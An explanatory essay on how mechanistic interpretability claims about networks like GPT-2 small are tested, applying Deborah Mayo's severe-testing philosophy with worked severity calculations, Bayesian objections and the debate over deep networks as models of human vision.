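# What counts as a severe test of a claim about a neural network's internals

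## What do researchers claim about a network's internals, and how do they check it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine a network's parts and internal activity and try to describe in human terms what the parts do. Nobody knows this in advance, because developers design only the training process and the network learns its own way of doing the task (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers therefore take the network apart, propose a function for each part, and test the proposal. Some of the resulting claims bear on safety, such as the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability or has no aims that its outputs conceal.

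### One model and one sentence

GPT-2 small is a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards and makes it convenient to study. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of the same pattern, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

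The model first turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then update these lists in turn. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At the word "to", a head computes a weight for every token up to that point, then adds information from those tokens to the list at "to" in proportion to their weights. When most of the weight falls on "Mary", researchers say the head attends to "Mary". The rest of the layer transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at "to" into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The score for "Mary" is 3.56 higher than the score for "John" on average across such sentences, and Wang and colleagues use this gap to measure how well the model does the task.

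The network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and they change with every input. Its weights are set during training and then stay fixed.

A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, such as "this name has appeared before". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features less often in single neurons than in directions in the activations. A direction is a weighted combination of the 768 numbers, and it should grow when the property is present. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that the word "feature" is used for both the direction inside the network and the property outside it. The difference matters because a direction can be real while its label is wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,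 require that a feature affect the network's behaviour as well as track a concept, but many other papers use a weaker definition.

A circuit is a part of the network that researchers believe performs a task. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads. They say it finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others reduce later heads' attention to "John", and the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

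### The main methods

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on recorded activations. For example, they might record the activations at "to" for thousands of sentences, label each recording with the name that occurred twice, and check whether the classifier recovers the label on new sentences. If it does, the activations contain that information. But a linear probe can score poorly even when the information is almost perfectly recoverable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Let two properties *f*₁ and *f*₂ each be present (1) or absent (0), independently and with probability *p*, and let the network store both in one number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A linear probe can explain at most half of the variance in either property. A decoder that infers the first property when *h* is positive, the second when *h* is negative, and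 neither when *h* is zero errs only when both are present. It explains 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance in each property, which is about 99% when *p* is 0.01.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set that it learns at the same time. Researchers then read the texts on which a direction is active and write a description of it. They observe how closely the sum matches the original activations and which texts activate each direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different sets of directions can match about equally well. A close match therefore does not show that the network itself uses the learned set.

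In ablation, researchers remove a component, such as an attention head, and record how the network's output changes. They have to choose what to put in place of the component's own output, and the measured effect depends on that choice as well as on the component. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since later layers may rely on a head's usual output, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. They instead replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but erases the information about who is who.

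In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy activations from one run into the other. If they copy a head's output from a sentence about other people into the run about Mary and John, and the score of "Mary" drops, the prediction depended on that output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, a refinement that makes the swap only along chosen routes, so it can measure a head's direct effect on the output separately from its effects through later heads.

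Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs. If a chatbot then refuses more requests, the researcher has found a way to influence refusal. Joshi and colleagues caution against concluding more than that, because the direction may mix several concepts, and adding it may work through a shortcut that the network does not ordinarily use.

### What the claims assert

Papers use much the same verbs to report results from all these methods, so "represents" or "computes" may mean quite different things in different papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information a network represents, the information it uses, the parts that affect a behaviour, the job each part does, and how those jobs fit together. The table follows these distinctions and adds claims that something is absent. Head 9.9 is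 one of the Name Mover Heads and is in layer 9, counting from zero.

| What the claim asserts | Example | Usual evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property can be read from the activations | The activations at "to" reveal which name occurred twice | A probe predicts it on new sentences | Whether later layers read it |
| The network uses the property | The choice of "Mary" depends on that information | Changing the information changes the choice as expected | Where and how the network uses it |
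| A component matters for a task | Head 9.9 affects the score of "Mary" | Ablation or patching | What the component does |
| A component plays a named role | Head 9.9 copies names | Tests of the specific operation | Whether the role holds on other text |
| The network runs a named algorithm | It discards the repeated name and outputs the other | The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | Whether another account fits as well |
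| Something is absent | The model has no hidden goal | A search finds nothing | Whether the search could have found it |

Joshi and colleagues make similar distinctions for refusal. If the activations at some layer predict refusals, researchers can say that refusal is readable there, but not yet that the layer produces it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the prompts tested. Calling this the refusal mechanism, or expecting it to hold up against new attacks, would be a further step.

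Claims that something is absent from a network differ from the others because they cover the whole network and every input. They are also among the claims people most want from interpretability. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

### One head, several claims

Head 9.9 shows how much these claims can differ. It is one of three Name Mover Heads, which at the end of the sentence put on average 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. This suggests that the model uses that attention, but an attention pattern alone does not establish it. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four other heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In fragments like "The woman by the window is", they forced all four heads to attend only to "window". They then measured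 the model's preference for continuations that suit a woman over ones that suit a window, on a scale where 1 means that the model behaves as if "woman" were the only noun and 0 as if "window" were. The preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. On this measure, the effect was not reliably larger than that of redirecting four random heads, but it was on a second measure that used the whole next-word distribution.

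The evidence for head 9.9 goes further. Path patching its direct route to the output considerably lowers the score gap between the names, so the head matters. To test its role, Wang and colleagues computed what each Name Mover Head would write if it attended fully to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so "copies names" looks like a good description.

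The model doesn't need these three heads for the task. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the score gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, had taken over the copying. The evidence for the three heads' role was good, but it didn't show that they were necessary. A researcher who had begun with the ablation might have wrongly dismissed them as unimportant.

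A described role can also fit the sentences tested but be too narrow for the head. Head 10.7 lowers the score of the name it attends to, and Wang and colleagues labelled it a Negative Name Mover Head. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied it on ordinary web text and found that it does something more general. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of a second "love". To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, they deleted everything the head does except this operation, measured how far the model's predictions moved, and divided by the movement when they deleted the head's direct effect entirely. One minus that ratio was 76.9%, which left nearly a quarter of the effect unexplained. They considered this the most complete account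 of any language-model component at the time.

The claim about the algorithm needs still more evidence. When researchers ran the 26-head circuit alone, it reached 87% of the full model's score gap, a measure of the circuit's faithfulness. A complete circuit should also respond as the full model does when researchers remove the same heads from both. It did for most removals, but an automated search found sets of heads whose removal left the two score gaps differing by as much as 3.09, compared with the intact model's gap of 3.56.

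### Why inspecting every number does not settle it

GPT-2 small always gives the same scores for the same input, and anyone can download its weights and print every activation. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed how useful such access can be. They built two small networks whose outputs had identical statistics for every input at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay could tell them apart. When they recorded a single internal unit, about 17 trials gave odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network.

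However, a claim such as "head 9.9 copies names" summarises what the head does over an enormous range of texts, while a printout covers one text at a time. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. The number of combinations of parts also grows exponentially. He and colleagues could test all 16,384 subsets of 14 influential heads, but the model's full set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

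Researchers also have to choose whether to describe the weights in terms of neurons, heads or directions. Williams and colleagues argue that no single way of dividing up a network is correct, though some ways serve particular purposes better than others. Even counting the heads that carry the answer requires choosing a success rate that counts as carrying it. In one study, He and colleagues counted these heads in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that differed from one another only in the random seed, the starting point for the random choices in training. All six models picked the right name in 98.9% to 99.8% of cases, but GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others needed two. With the threshold at 0.95, models that differed only in their seed needed either two or three.

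Once He and colleagues had fixed the threshold, the prompts and the permitted interventions, they could certify 220 of 223 claims about circuits and a refusal mechanism, in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. But the claims they could settle this way were narrow. Showing that a pair of attention heads is enough to carry an answer on a set of prompts does not show what they compute.

Published claims are often worded less carefully. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half the claims could be read as asserting more than the methods support. Language models did most of the annotation, and the share ranges from 47% to 54% depending on the coding rules. The study assessed how the claims were worded, not whether the findings were true.

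Better wording would help, but these methods would still produce something to interpret whatever the network is like. An SAE always yields a set of directions, ranking heads by ablation effect always puts some head first, and a patient reader of examples can usually think of a description that fits. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes interpretability research as generally prone to false positives, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that one of the field's key challenges is telling accurate explanations from narratives that people impose. If a method yields a plausible story about nearly any network, including networks for which the story is false, then the story's plausibility gives little reason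 to believe it.

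## What makes a test severe?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory should rule out some observations, and that scientists should then look hard for them. He held that observations support a theory only if they come from "serious attempts to refute the theory", as Deborah Mayo (2006) quotes him in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*.

Popper was more reserved about what a theory gains by surviving tests. He thought the theory may be true, but its survival is only a record of past performance, and nobody has grounds to rely on it. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, argue that researchers can often work out how often a test would mislead them, and that if it would rarely do so, passing it is a reason to accept the claim. These rates are the test's error probabilities.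 Popper had no such account, and Mayo thinks he never adequately defined severity. She developed her own definition in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), then with the economist Aris Spanos, and at greatest length in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018).

### The weak requirement and the strong one

Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little or no ability to find the claim's flaws. Mayo (2019), in *How My Book Begins*, calls this the weak severity requirement and labels cases that violate it "bad evidence, no test".

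Mayo's favourite example of a test that isn't severe is a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints bull's-eyes around the tightest clusters of holes. The holes do lie inside the bull's-eyes, but they would have done so however badly he shot. A researcher does the same if she describes a sparse autoencoder's direction from the twenty texts that activate it most, and then presents those texts as evidence for the description. Mayo allows using the same data to form a claim and to test it, since in some cases that can still be a stringent test. It isn't one here, because the researcher could have found a description to fit any twenty texts.

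For the strong requirement, Mayo (2019) holds in *Severity* that a claim has evidence in its favour just to the extent that it survives a test that was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none. She illustrates this with her own weight. Before a trip to Britain, she weighs herself on three scales, which give nearly identical readings and all show the extra three pounds when she holds three copies of a one-pound book. When she returns, all three show a gain of at least four pounds and still weigh the books correctly. For the scales to be wrong about her, all three would have to go wrong together, and only for objects whose weight she doesn't already know.

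Weighing the books is a positive control, a check that the method finds something the researcher knows is there. Without it, three matching readings would be weaker evidence, because three scales with the same fault would also agree. Similarly, if a researcher studies an attention head with three methods but uses the same prompts and the same replacement for the head's output each time, one bad choice could skew all three results.

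Mayo says that a reader who accepts the weak requirement but rejects the strong one can still follow much of her argument. If a claim fails the weak requirement, nobody has yet tested it in a way that could have exposed a mistake, but that doesn't make the claim false, or even improbable.

### A claim, a test and a result

Mayo and Spanos set two conditions for a claim to pass a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must be one that would very probably have given a result that agrees less well if the claim were false. They write severity as a function of the test, the result and the claim, because changing any one of them can change the severity.

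One example is a student who scores very high on a hard exam. If students who haven't mastered most of the material almost never score that high, the score is good evidence that this student has. A lower score, or the same score on an easier exam, would be weaker evidence. The strength of the evidence also depends on the conclusion being drawn. The same high score may be excellent evidence that the student knows the material now but poor evidence that she will remember it in five years, because students who will soon forget it could score just as high. Calling an experiment a severe test is therefore incomplete without saying which claim it tests.

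### Working out a severity

For a claim about an average, severity is easy to calculate. Suppose researchers ablate an attention head and record how far the score of the right answer falls. Over 100 prompts, the average drop is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, or 1/√100 = 0.1. It measures how much the average would vary across repeated experiments with new sets of 100 prompts.

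Let μ be the true average drop over all prompts of this kind, and let x̄ = 0.2 be the average they observed. They want to know how severely the experiment tested the claim that μ exceeds some value μ₁. If the claim is false, μ is μ₁ or less. A result that agrees less well with the claim is an average smaller than 0.2, so severity is the probability of a smaller average when μ is no more than μ₁. That probability is lowest when μ equals μ₁ exactly, and Mayo and Spanos use this worst case:

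SEV(μ > μ₁) = P(X̄ ≤ x̄; μ = μ₁) = Φ((x̄ − μ₁) / standard error)

Here X̄ is the average that a repetition of the experiment would give, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution below z.

| Claim | (x̄ − μ₁) / standard error | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The drop exceeds 0 | 2 | 0.98 |
| The drop exceeds 0.1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| The drop exceeds 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The drop exceeds 0.3 | −1 | 0.16 |

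The same result is therefore good evidence that removing the head lowers the score and fair evidence that the drop is more than 0.1. It is no useful evidence that the drop is more than 0.2, although 0.2 is the best single estimate, because if the true drop were exactly 0.2, half of all repetitions would still give an average drop above 0.2.

For the opposite claim, that the drop is at most μ₁, severity is one minus the figure in the table. Researchers need this when an experiment finds little effect. Suppose they ablate another head, with the same standard error, and the average drop is only 0.05. That isn't significant by the usual conventions, so they may want to report that the head does nothing for the task. But the severity of "the drop is at most 0" is just 0.31. The severity is 0.69 for "at most 0.1" and 0.99 for "at most 0.3", so they can rule out a large effect but not a small one.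 Mayo and Spanos describe a fictional Ms Rosy who makes this mistake. She infers from an insignificant result that any increase is no greater than 0.1, although the test would have given a result that insignificant 84% of the time if the increase were exactly 0.1.

These figures also depend on treating the 100 prompts as independent draws from the kind of text the claim covers. If the prompts were 25 sentences in four almost identical versions each, the standard error would be closer to 0.2, and the severity of "the drop exceeds 0" would fall from 0.98 to about 0.84. Mayo and Spanos therefore want researchers to test a statistical model's assumptions before they trust the error probabilities that follow from it.

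### Why the same experiment says nothing about names

The ablation that gave 0.98 for "the drop exceeds 0" did not test the claim "this head tracks names" at all. The head might instead track where the last noun stood or which words occurred twice, or it might supply a constant signal that later layers need to work normally. Removing it could lower the score by 0.2 in any of these cases. If the names claim were false in one of these ways, a result this favourable would have been at least as likely as if the claim were true, so the second condition fails.

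With 10,000 prompts, the standard error would shrink to 0.01, and if the average drop stayed at 0.2, the severity of "the drop exceeds 0.1" would be practically 1. But the names claim would be no better tested than before. Mayo and Spanos cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who complained that researchers in his own field drew conclusions about theories from statistical results in this way. They would find an effect significant at the 0.001 level and treat the theory that predicted it as if it had support of about 0.999, even though a great many other theories also predict some effect.

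To test the claim that a head tracks names, researchers need an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. They could swap the two names and change nothing else in the sentence. If the head tracks a name rather than a position, it should follow the name to its new place. They could also replace the names with "the doctor" and "the lawyer". If the head behaves just as before, "names" was too narrow a description. Each experiment can expose only certain mistakes, so support for the claim builds as different experiments rule out different rivals.

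No formula gives a single severity for the claim "this head tracks names". A claim that the drop exceeds 0.1 is false only if the drop is 0.1 or less, so the probability needed to assess severity can be calculated. The same can't be done for a claim about what a head does, because nobody has a list of everything else the head might do. An early critique, *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity*, faults Mayo's 1996 book for not explaining how to compute probabilities assuming a hypothesis is false. Mayo and Spanos accept that many assessments of severity will be qualitative, like a teacher's judgement that an exam is hard.

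The ablation does not count against the names claim either. Mayo and Spanos point out that a claim and its denial can both have low severity. This happens when an experiment does not help distinguish between them.

### How severity differs from similar ideas

Before they see the data, researchers fix a test's significance level, the rate at which they would find an effect if there were none. At a level of 0.025, they conclude from the ablation test that there is a drop whenever the average exceeds 0.196, so averages of 0.2 and 0.5 lead to the same conclusion. Severity, by contrast, depends on the average they obtain. The claim that the drop exceeds 0.1 has a severity of 0.84 after an average of 0.2, and more than 0.999 after an average of 0.5.

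Power is the probability that the test will report an effect if the true effect has a given size. For a true drop of 0.3 the power of this test is about 0.85, which might seem to strengthen any positive result it gives. Yet after an average of 0.2, the severity of "the drop exceeds 0.3" is only 0.16. A test that easily detects a drop of 0.3 will often report an effect when the drop is smaller, so a bare report of an effect is weak evidence for one that large. (Mayo and Spanos present severity for negative results as power with the cutoff moved to the observed value, a reading that *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* disputes.)

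A likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses. An average drop of 0.2 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable if the true drop is 0.2 as if it is 0. That ratio stays the same if the researchers ablated all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and reported only the one with the largest drop, but the severity changes. If no head had any effect, and chance errors in the 144 averages were independent, at least one average would reach 0.2 about 96% of the time, so the severity of "this head's drop exceeds 0" would fall from 0.98 to about 0.04. Ablating the chosen head again on 100 fresh prompts, and getting 0.2 again, would bring it back to 0.98. Mayo regards this sensitivity to how researchers searched as a main advantage of her approach. Bayes factors are related to likelihood ratios, and she criticises statisticians who recommend them on the ground that they work without any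 knowledge of the sampling plan.

A claim's posterior probability is its probability given the evidence, and calculating it requires a prior probability, which is the claim's probability before the evidence. Suppose that one head in a hundred lowers the score by 0.2 when removed and that the other 99 have no effect. A researcher picks a head at random, runs the experiment and gets an average of 0.2. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio of 7.4 gives a probability of about 7% that the head matters, though the claim passed with severity 0.98. Some critics think such cases refute Mayo's account. She answers that being well tested is different from being probable, and that a claim can also be probable before it is well tested. Physicists considered the Higgs particle probable, if not necessary, long before they had tested its existence well, around 2012.

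A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would conflict with it. "This head tracks names" is falsifiable because exchanging the names could show it to be wrong. But falsifiability is a property of the claim, so it held even when the researchers ran an ablation that could not have shown the claim to be wrong.

### Do deep networks see as people do?

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) applies this standard to the claim that certain neural networks are the best available models of how humans recognise objects. Many researchers have drawn that conclusion because these networks classify photographs of objects as accurately as people do, and predict people's errors and recordings from human and monkey brains better than competing models. The paper objects that a system can make good predictions while working quite differently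 from the thing it predicts. It borrows an example from other researchers, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two have almost nothing in common inside.

Much of their criticism concerns Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that rates networks on how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. One study it draws on showed people and networks the same objects as photographs, as line drawings and in other forms, to find out how much each group relied on shape. Brain-Score averages over these conditions, so a network that relies on texture can make up for poor predictions in one condition with good ones in another, and the average won't reveal which feature it used. In the photographs, shape, colour and texture usually go together, so a network can predict human responses well using any of them.

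Bowers and colleagues contrast this with an experiment that changes one thing at a time. In 1996 the psychologists John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to recognise simple objects made of connected lines, then showed them two kinds of altered object. In one, a single line had moved from above its neighbour to below it, or the reverse, but the picture as a whole had hardly changed. In the other, two lines had moved and more of the picture was different, but every line that had been above another was still above it. Across five experiments, people often mistook the altered objects for the originals when these above-below relations were unchanged, but rarely when one had changed. When Malhotra and colleagues trained networks on the original objects, the networks mistook both kinds of altered object for the originals. The networks remained insensitive to the relations even after being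 explicitly trained on them.

The claim is that these networks, like people, represent an object by its parts and how they are arranged. A network that registers only the parts could do well on ordinary photographs, where the parts nearly always have their usual arrangement, but it would very probably fail when one part moves from above another to below it. The claim could therefore have passed any number of tests on ordinary photographs while being false, but it failed this experiment.

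Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that severe tests matter especially for opaque models with many free parameters, which may solve one task in many different ways. They partly blame peer review for how seldom researchers run such tests. In their account, reviewers and editors often reject papers that only show a difference between networks and people, and want a "solution", meaning a network that behaves more like a person. This gives researchers who want to publish a reason to design studies that bring out similarities.

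In a January blog post, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition*, Mayo (2026) endorsed the paper's argument that many celebrated demonstrations of similarity fail even the weak requirement. She suggested replacing Bowers and colleagues' term "negative results", which readers may confuse with null results in statistics. A null result usually means that an experiment failed to find something. The experiment on relations found a difference where the claim implied there would be none, so Mayo would call this a falsifying result. She added that adjusting a network until its outputs match people's would not rescue the claim, because the adjustment could produce that match whatever the network does inside.

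Mayo also wondered whether the field was changing, and Bowers replied under her post that there was some progress but not much. He mentioned a recent Brain-Score competition that asked researchers to build benchmarks on which models would fail. But two machine learning conferences had rejected his group's toolkit for running psychological experiments on networks, one of them twice, and one reviewer complained that the results left it unclear how to improve the models. Another rejection concerned Centaur, a language model trained to predict human behaviour. In a paper in *Nature*, it predicted behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, on data held back from training. Bowers and his colleagues changed the materials instead, and found that Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, where people manage about seven, and would produce a response time of one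 millisecond if asked to. *Nature* declined their commentary, partly because Centaur's creators had acknowledged that it was not a theory and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations.

The result about digits is strong evidence that Centaur does not share the limits of human short-term memory. The evidence about reviewers is weaker by Bowers's own standard, because he selected the examples, they come largely from his own group's submissions, and journals reject most papers of every kind. A more severe test would send reviewers matched papers that differ only in whether they find that the network resembles people.

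Defenders of the networks have several answers. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, Love and Mok (2023) object to giving up models that can recognise objects in favour of toy models that satisfy a checklist of laboratory findings. They see little point in falsifying models that everybody knows are wrong and incomplete, and would rather ask which available model is most probable given the data. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value deep networks as a general framework for studying human cognition as a whole while still attending to individual phenomena. Others reply that the failures are specific to current networks, and that different training or architectures may remove them.

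In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues object to the claims people make about existing deep networks. They say they don't want anyone to abandon deep networks, and they agree that better training may help. They also argue that a comparison of models depends on which data go into it, and that the comparisons so far leave out most of the psychological findings that networks fail to reproduce. They grant that networks do reproduce some psychological findings. For example, networks trained on photographs are sensitive to many of the shape features that a leading theory of human object recognition relies on. This result surprised them, and they then replicated it.

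Love and Mok point to work from their laboratory in which researchers replaced the activity in one layer of a network with a transformed version of human brain activity recorded for the same picture. The network still recognised objects more often than chance would allow, and they took this as evidence that brains and networks represent objects in similar ways. Bowers and colleagues answer that accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in the other. They also doubt that a better score would settle the matter, because brain signals about shape might map onto network signals about texture well enough to help the network recognise objects. Above-chance accuracy is good evidence that the brain recordings contain something the network can use, but much weaker evidence that the representations are similar, since dissimilar ones could also beat chance.

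The defenders are right that a failure counts only against the networks that failed. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* describes networks that learned from sequences of views of a scene and information about the viewer's movement. Without further training, they matched people on a benchmark of three-dimensional shape where standard vision models had fallen well short. They also predicted which items people got wrong and how long people took. Matching errors and response times is harder than matching accuracy, so the result is evidence of a closer resemblance to people. But these comparisons do not test whether the networks notice when one part of an object moves from above another to below it.

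## Is severity the right measure of evidence?

Love and Mok prefer to ask which model of vision is most probable given the data, rather than which has survived the hardest tests. Many philosophers and statisticians judge evidence in general this way. Most of them are Bayesians, who use probabilities to express how strongly someone should believe a claim and revise them by Bayes' theorem as data come in. Mayo instead uses probabilities to express how often a method would go wrong. The two sides have argued for decades, but only some of their disagreements affect what a researcher should conclude about a neural network.

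### Base rates

Suppose an automated search of a network proposes 1,000 mechanisms, of which 20 are real. A test passes 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, so 18 real mechanisms and 49 of the 980 false ones pass. Only 18 of the 67 that pass, or 27%, are real, even though each passed a test that it would have had a 95% chance of failing if it were false.

In 1997 the philosopher Colin Howson used a medical example with the same structure to argue that Mayo's account is "demonstrably unsound". Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, sets out his argument in steps, which for the mechanisms would run roughly as follows:

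1. Severe testing tells researchers to believe in a mechanism that passes.
2. A mechanism that passes has a 27% chance of being real.
3. A method that tells people to believe something so improbable is unsound.
4. Therefore severe testing is unsound.

Mayo rejects the first premise, and Dethier thinks she is clearly right. If someone draws a mechanism at random from a pool where the share of real mechanisms is known, Mayo would apply Bayes' theorem and get 27% like anyone else. Statisticians developed significance tests for cases where no such share is known or even meaningful. Spanos (2010) also stresses that such tests don't assign probabilities to hypotheses.

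Mayo also denies that the rate among candidates measures how well anyone has tested a particular one. She imagines Isaac, a student with excellent test results from a town where one student in a thousand is ready for college. In her blog post *Comedy Hour at the Bayesian (Epistemology) Retreat* (2012), she calls it a fallacy to give Isaac a one-in-a-thousand chance of being ready because that is his town's rate. In Dethier's version, the test errs 5% of the time in each direction, so a Bayesian who starts from the town's rate would put Isaac's chance at about 2% even after he passes, which would leave little point in his taking the test.

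A mechanism can also belong to several pools. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 candidates are in the network's last layers, including 10 of the 20 real ones. About 9 real and 1.5 false mechanisms from those layers would pass, so 86% of those that pass would be real. A mechanism from those layers that passes therefore has a 27% or 86% chance of being real, depending on the pool, though the test was equally capable of exposing it if it were false. A Bayesian would sensibly use the narrower pool because it takes more information into account, but she needs to know what fraction of its candidates are real.

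The philosopher Peter Achinstein makes the objection more carefully. He argues that people want evidence to give them a good reason to believe a claim, which he thinks requires the claim to be highly probable. A severe test doesn't guarantee this, because a claim can pass one and still be improbable. Dethier answers that many philosophers think people want knowledge, and that a high probability isn't enough for it. Someone with one of 10,000 lottery tickets can be 99.99% sure that it will lose, but she doesn't know that it will, because she would be just as sure if it were the winning ticket. Error probabilities measure whether a method would have responded differently had the truth been different. Dethier considers this necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, and he doubts that Isaac's case would persuade anyone who didn't already sympathise with Mayo.

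Achinstein's point is a good one for anyone relying on the list of 67 mechanisms, since nearly three-quarters of it is wrong. But the 27% that are real depends on an invented rate of real mechanisms among the candidates. If 200 of the 1,000 candidates were real, 82% of the passes would be real, and nobody knows the true rate for the mechanisms that interpretability researchers propose. Both sides can recommend the same remedy, a second test whose errors are independent of the first's. With the same pass rates, the second test would leave about 16 real mechanisms and 2 or 3 false ones, so 87% would be real. The dispute therefore matters most when researchers accept many claims after a single test.

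### Do results that never occurred matter?

Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, according to which the evidence an experiment provides about competing hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. Severity also depends on how probable other results would have been. If the principle is right, severity can't be a measure of evidence.

The clearest disagreement is about when to stop collecting data. Suppose a researcher ablates a head that has no effect, checks the average change in score after every prompt, and stops once it is two standard errors from zero. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, points out that she is certain to reach that threshold eventually. Even if she checks only ten times, at equal intervals, her chance of a false positive at the usual 5% level is about 19%. Mayo concludes that the result is poor evidence. A Bayesian replies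 that the scores would have been the same if she had planned that number of prompts from the start, and that her plans don't affect what the head does.

Bayesians also have a guarantee. If a researcher fixes two precise hypotheses in advance and one of them is true, the chance that the data will ever favour the false one by a factor of 20 is at most 1 in 20, whatever rule she uses to stop collecting data. The guarantee doesn't hold if she chooses a hypothesis after seeing the data. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's observation that there is always the rival hypothesis "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". For example, a description of a sparse autoencoder's direction could list the twenty texts that activate it most. That description makes the observations certain, so no other description can have a higher likelihood.

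A Bayesian would give such a list a tiny prior probability. This works for absurd descriptions, but a patient researcher can usually find a plausible one. Mayo says the problem is that the method could hardly have failed to find something that fits, not that the description was improbable to begin with.

If an effect is ten standard errors from zero, none of this is likely to change the conclusion. But it can reverse the conclusion about a borderline effect or a description that somebody found by searching. In those cases readers need to know what the researcher tried, which is one reason to preregister a study (publish the plan before the experiment).

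### Severity as risky prediction

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, accept that Bayesians should care about severity, but they think it depends on the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. In their view, a test is severe when the competing hypotheses make specific predictions that differ sharply. Once the data are in, they measure the evidence by the Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio. If a hypothesis allows a range of values, the probability of the data under it is averaged over that range.

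Van Dongen and colleagues compare vague and specific predictions about two imaginary treatments for post-traumatic stress. The vague hypothesis puts treatment A's success rate below 50% and treatment B's above 50%, while the specific one puts them at 20–30% and 70–80%. Each is tested against a hypothesis that allows any pair of rates. When the results match the predictions perfectly, the specific hypothesis gets a Bayes factor of 4.37 from four patients per treatment, while the vague one gets 3.89 from twenty. The vague hypothesis covers a quarter of the possible pairs, so its Bayes factor can never exceed 4, whereas the specific one covers 1% and could reach 100. "This head matters for the task" is similarly vague, and evidence could support a claim much more strongly if it also correctly predicted how far the score would fall.

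Van Dongen and colleagues' main criticism of Mayo concerns an example from her 2018 book. A plant normally discharges water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 degrees would be an emergency. After an accident, 100 measurements average 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the temperature exceeds 153 has a severity of only 0.16, because the average is one standard error below 153. They object that the severity would still be 0.16 if the water were normally at 100 degrees, when an average of 152 would plainly call for action. They conclude that a measure of evidence must take the normal state into account, which Mayo's does not do.

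The table compares the two measures, using the Bayes factor for each exact temperature against 150.

| Temperature | Bayes factor against 150 | Severity of "hotter than this" |
|---|---|---|
| 151 | 4.5 | 0.84 |
| 152 | 7.4 | 0.50 |
| 153 | 4.5 | 0.16 |
| 154 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

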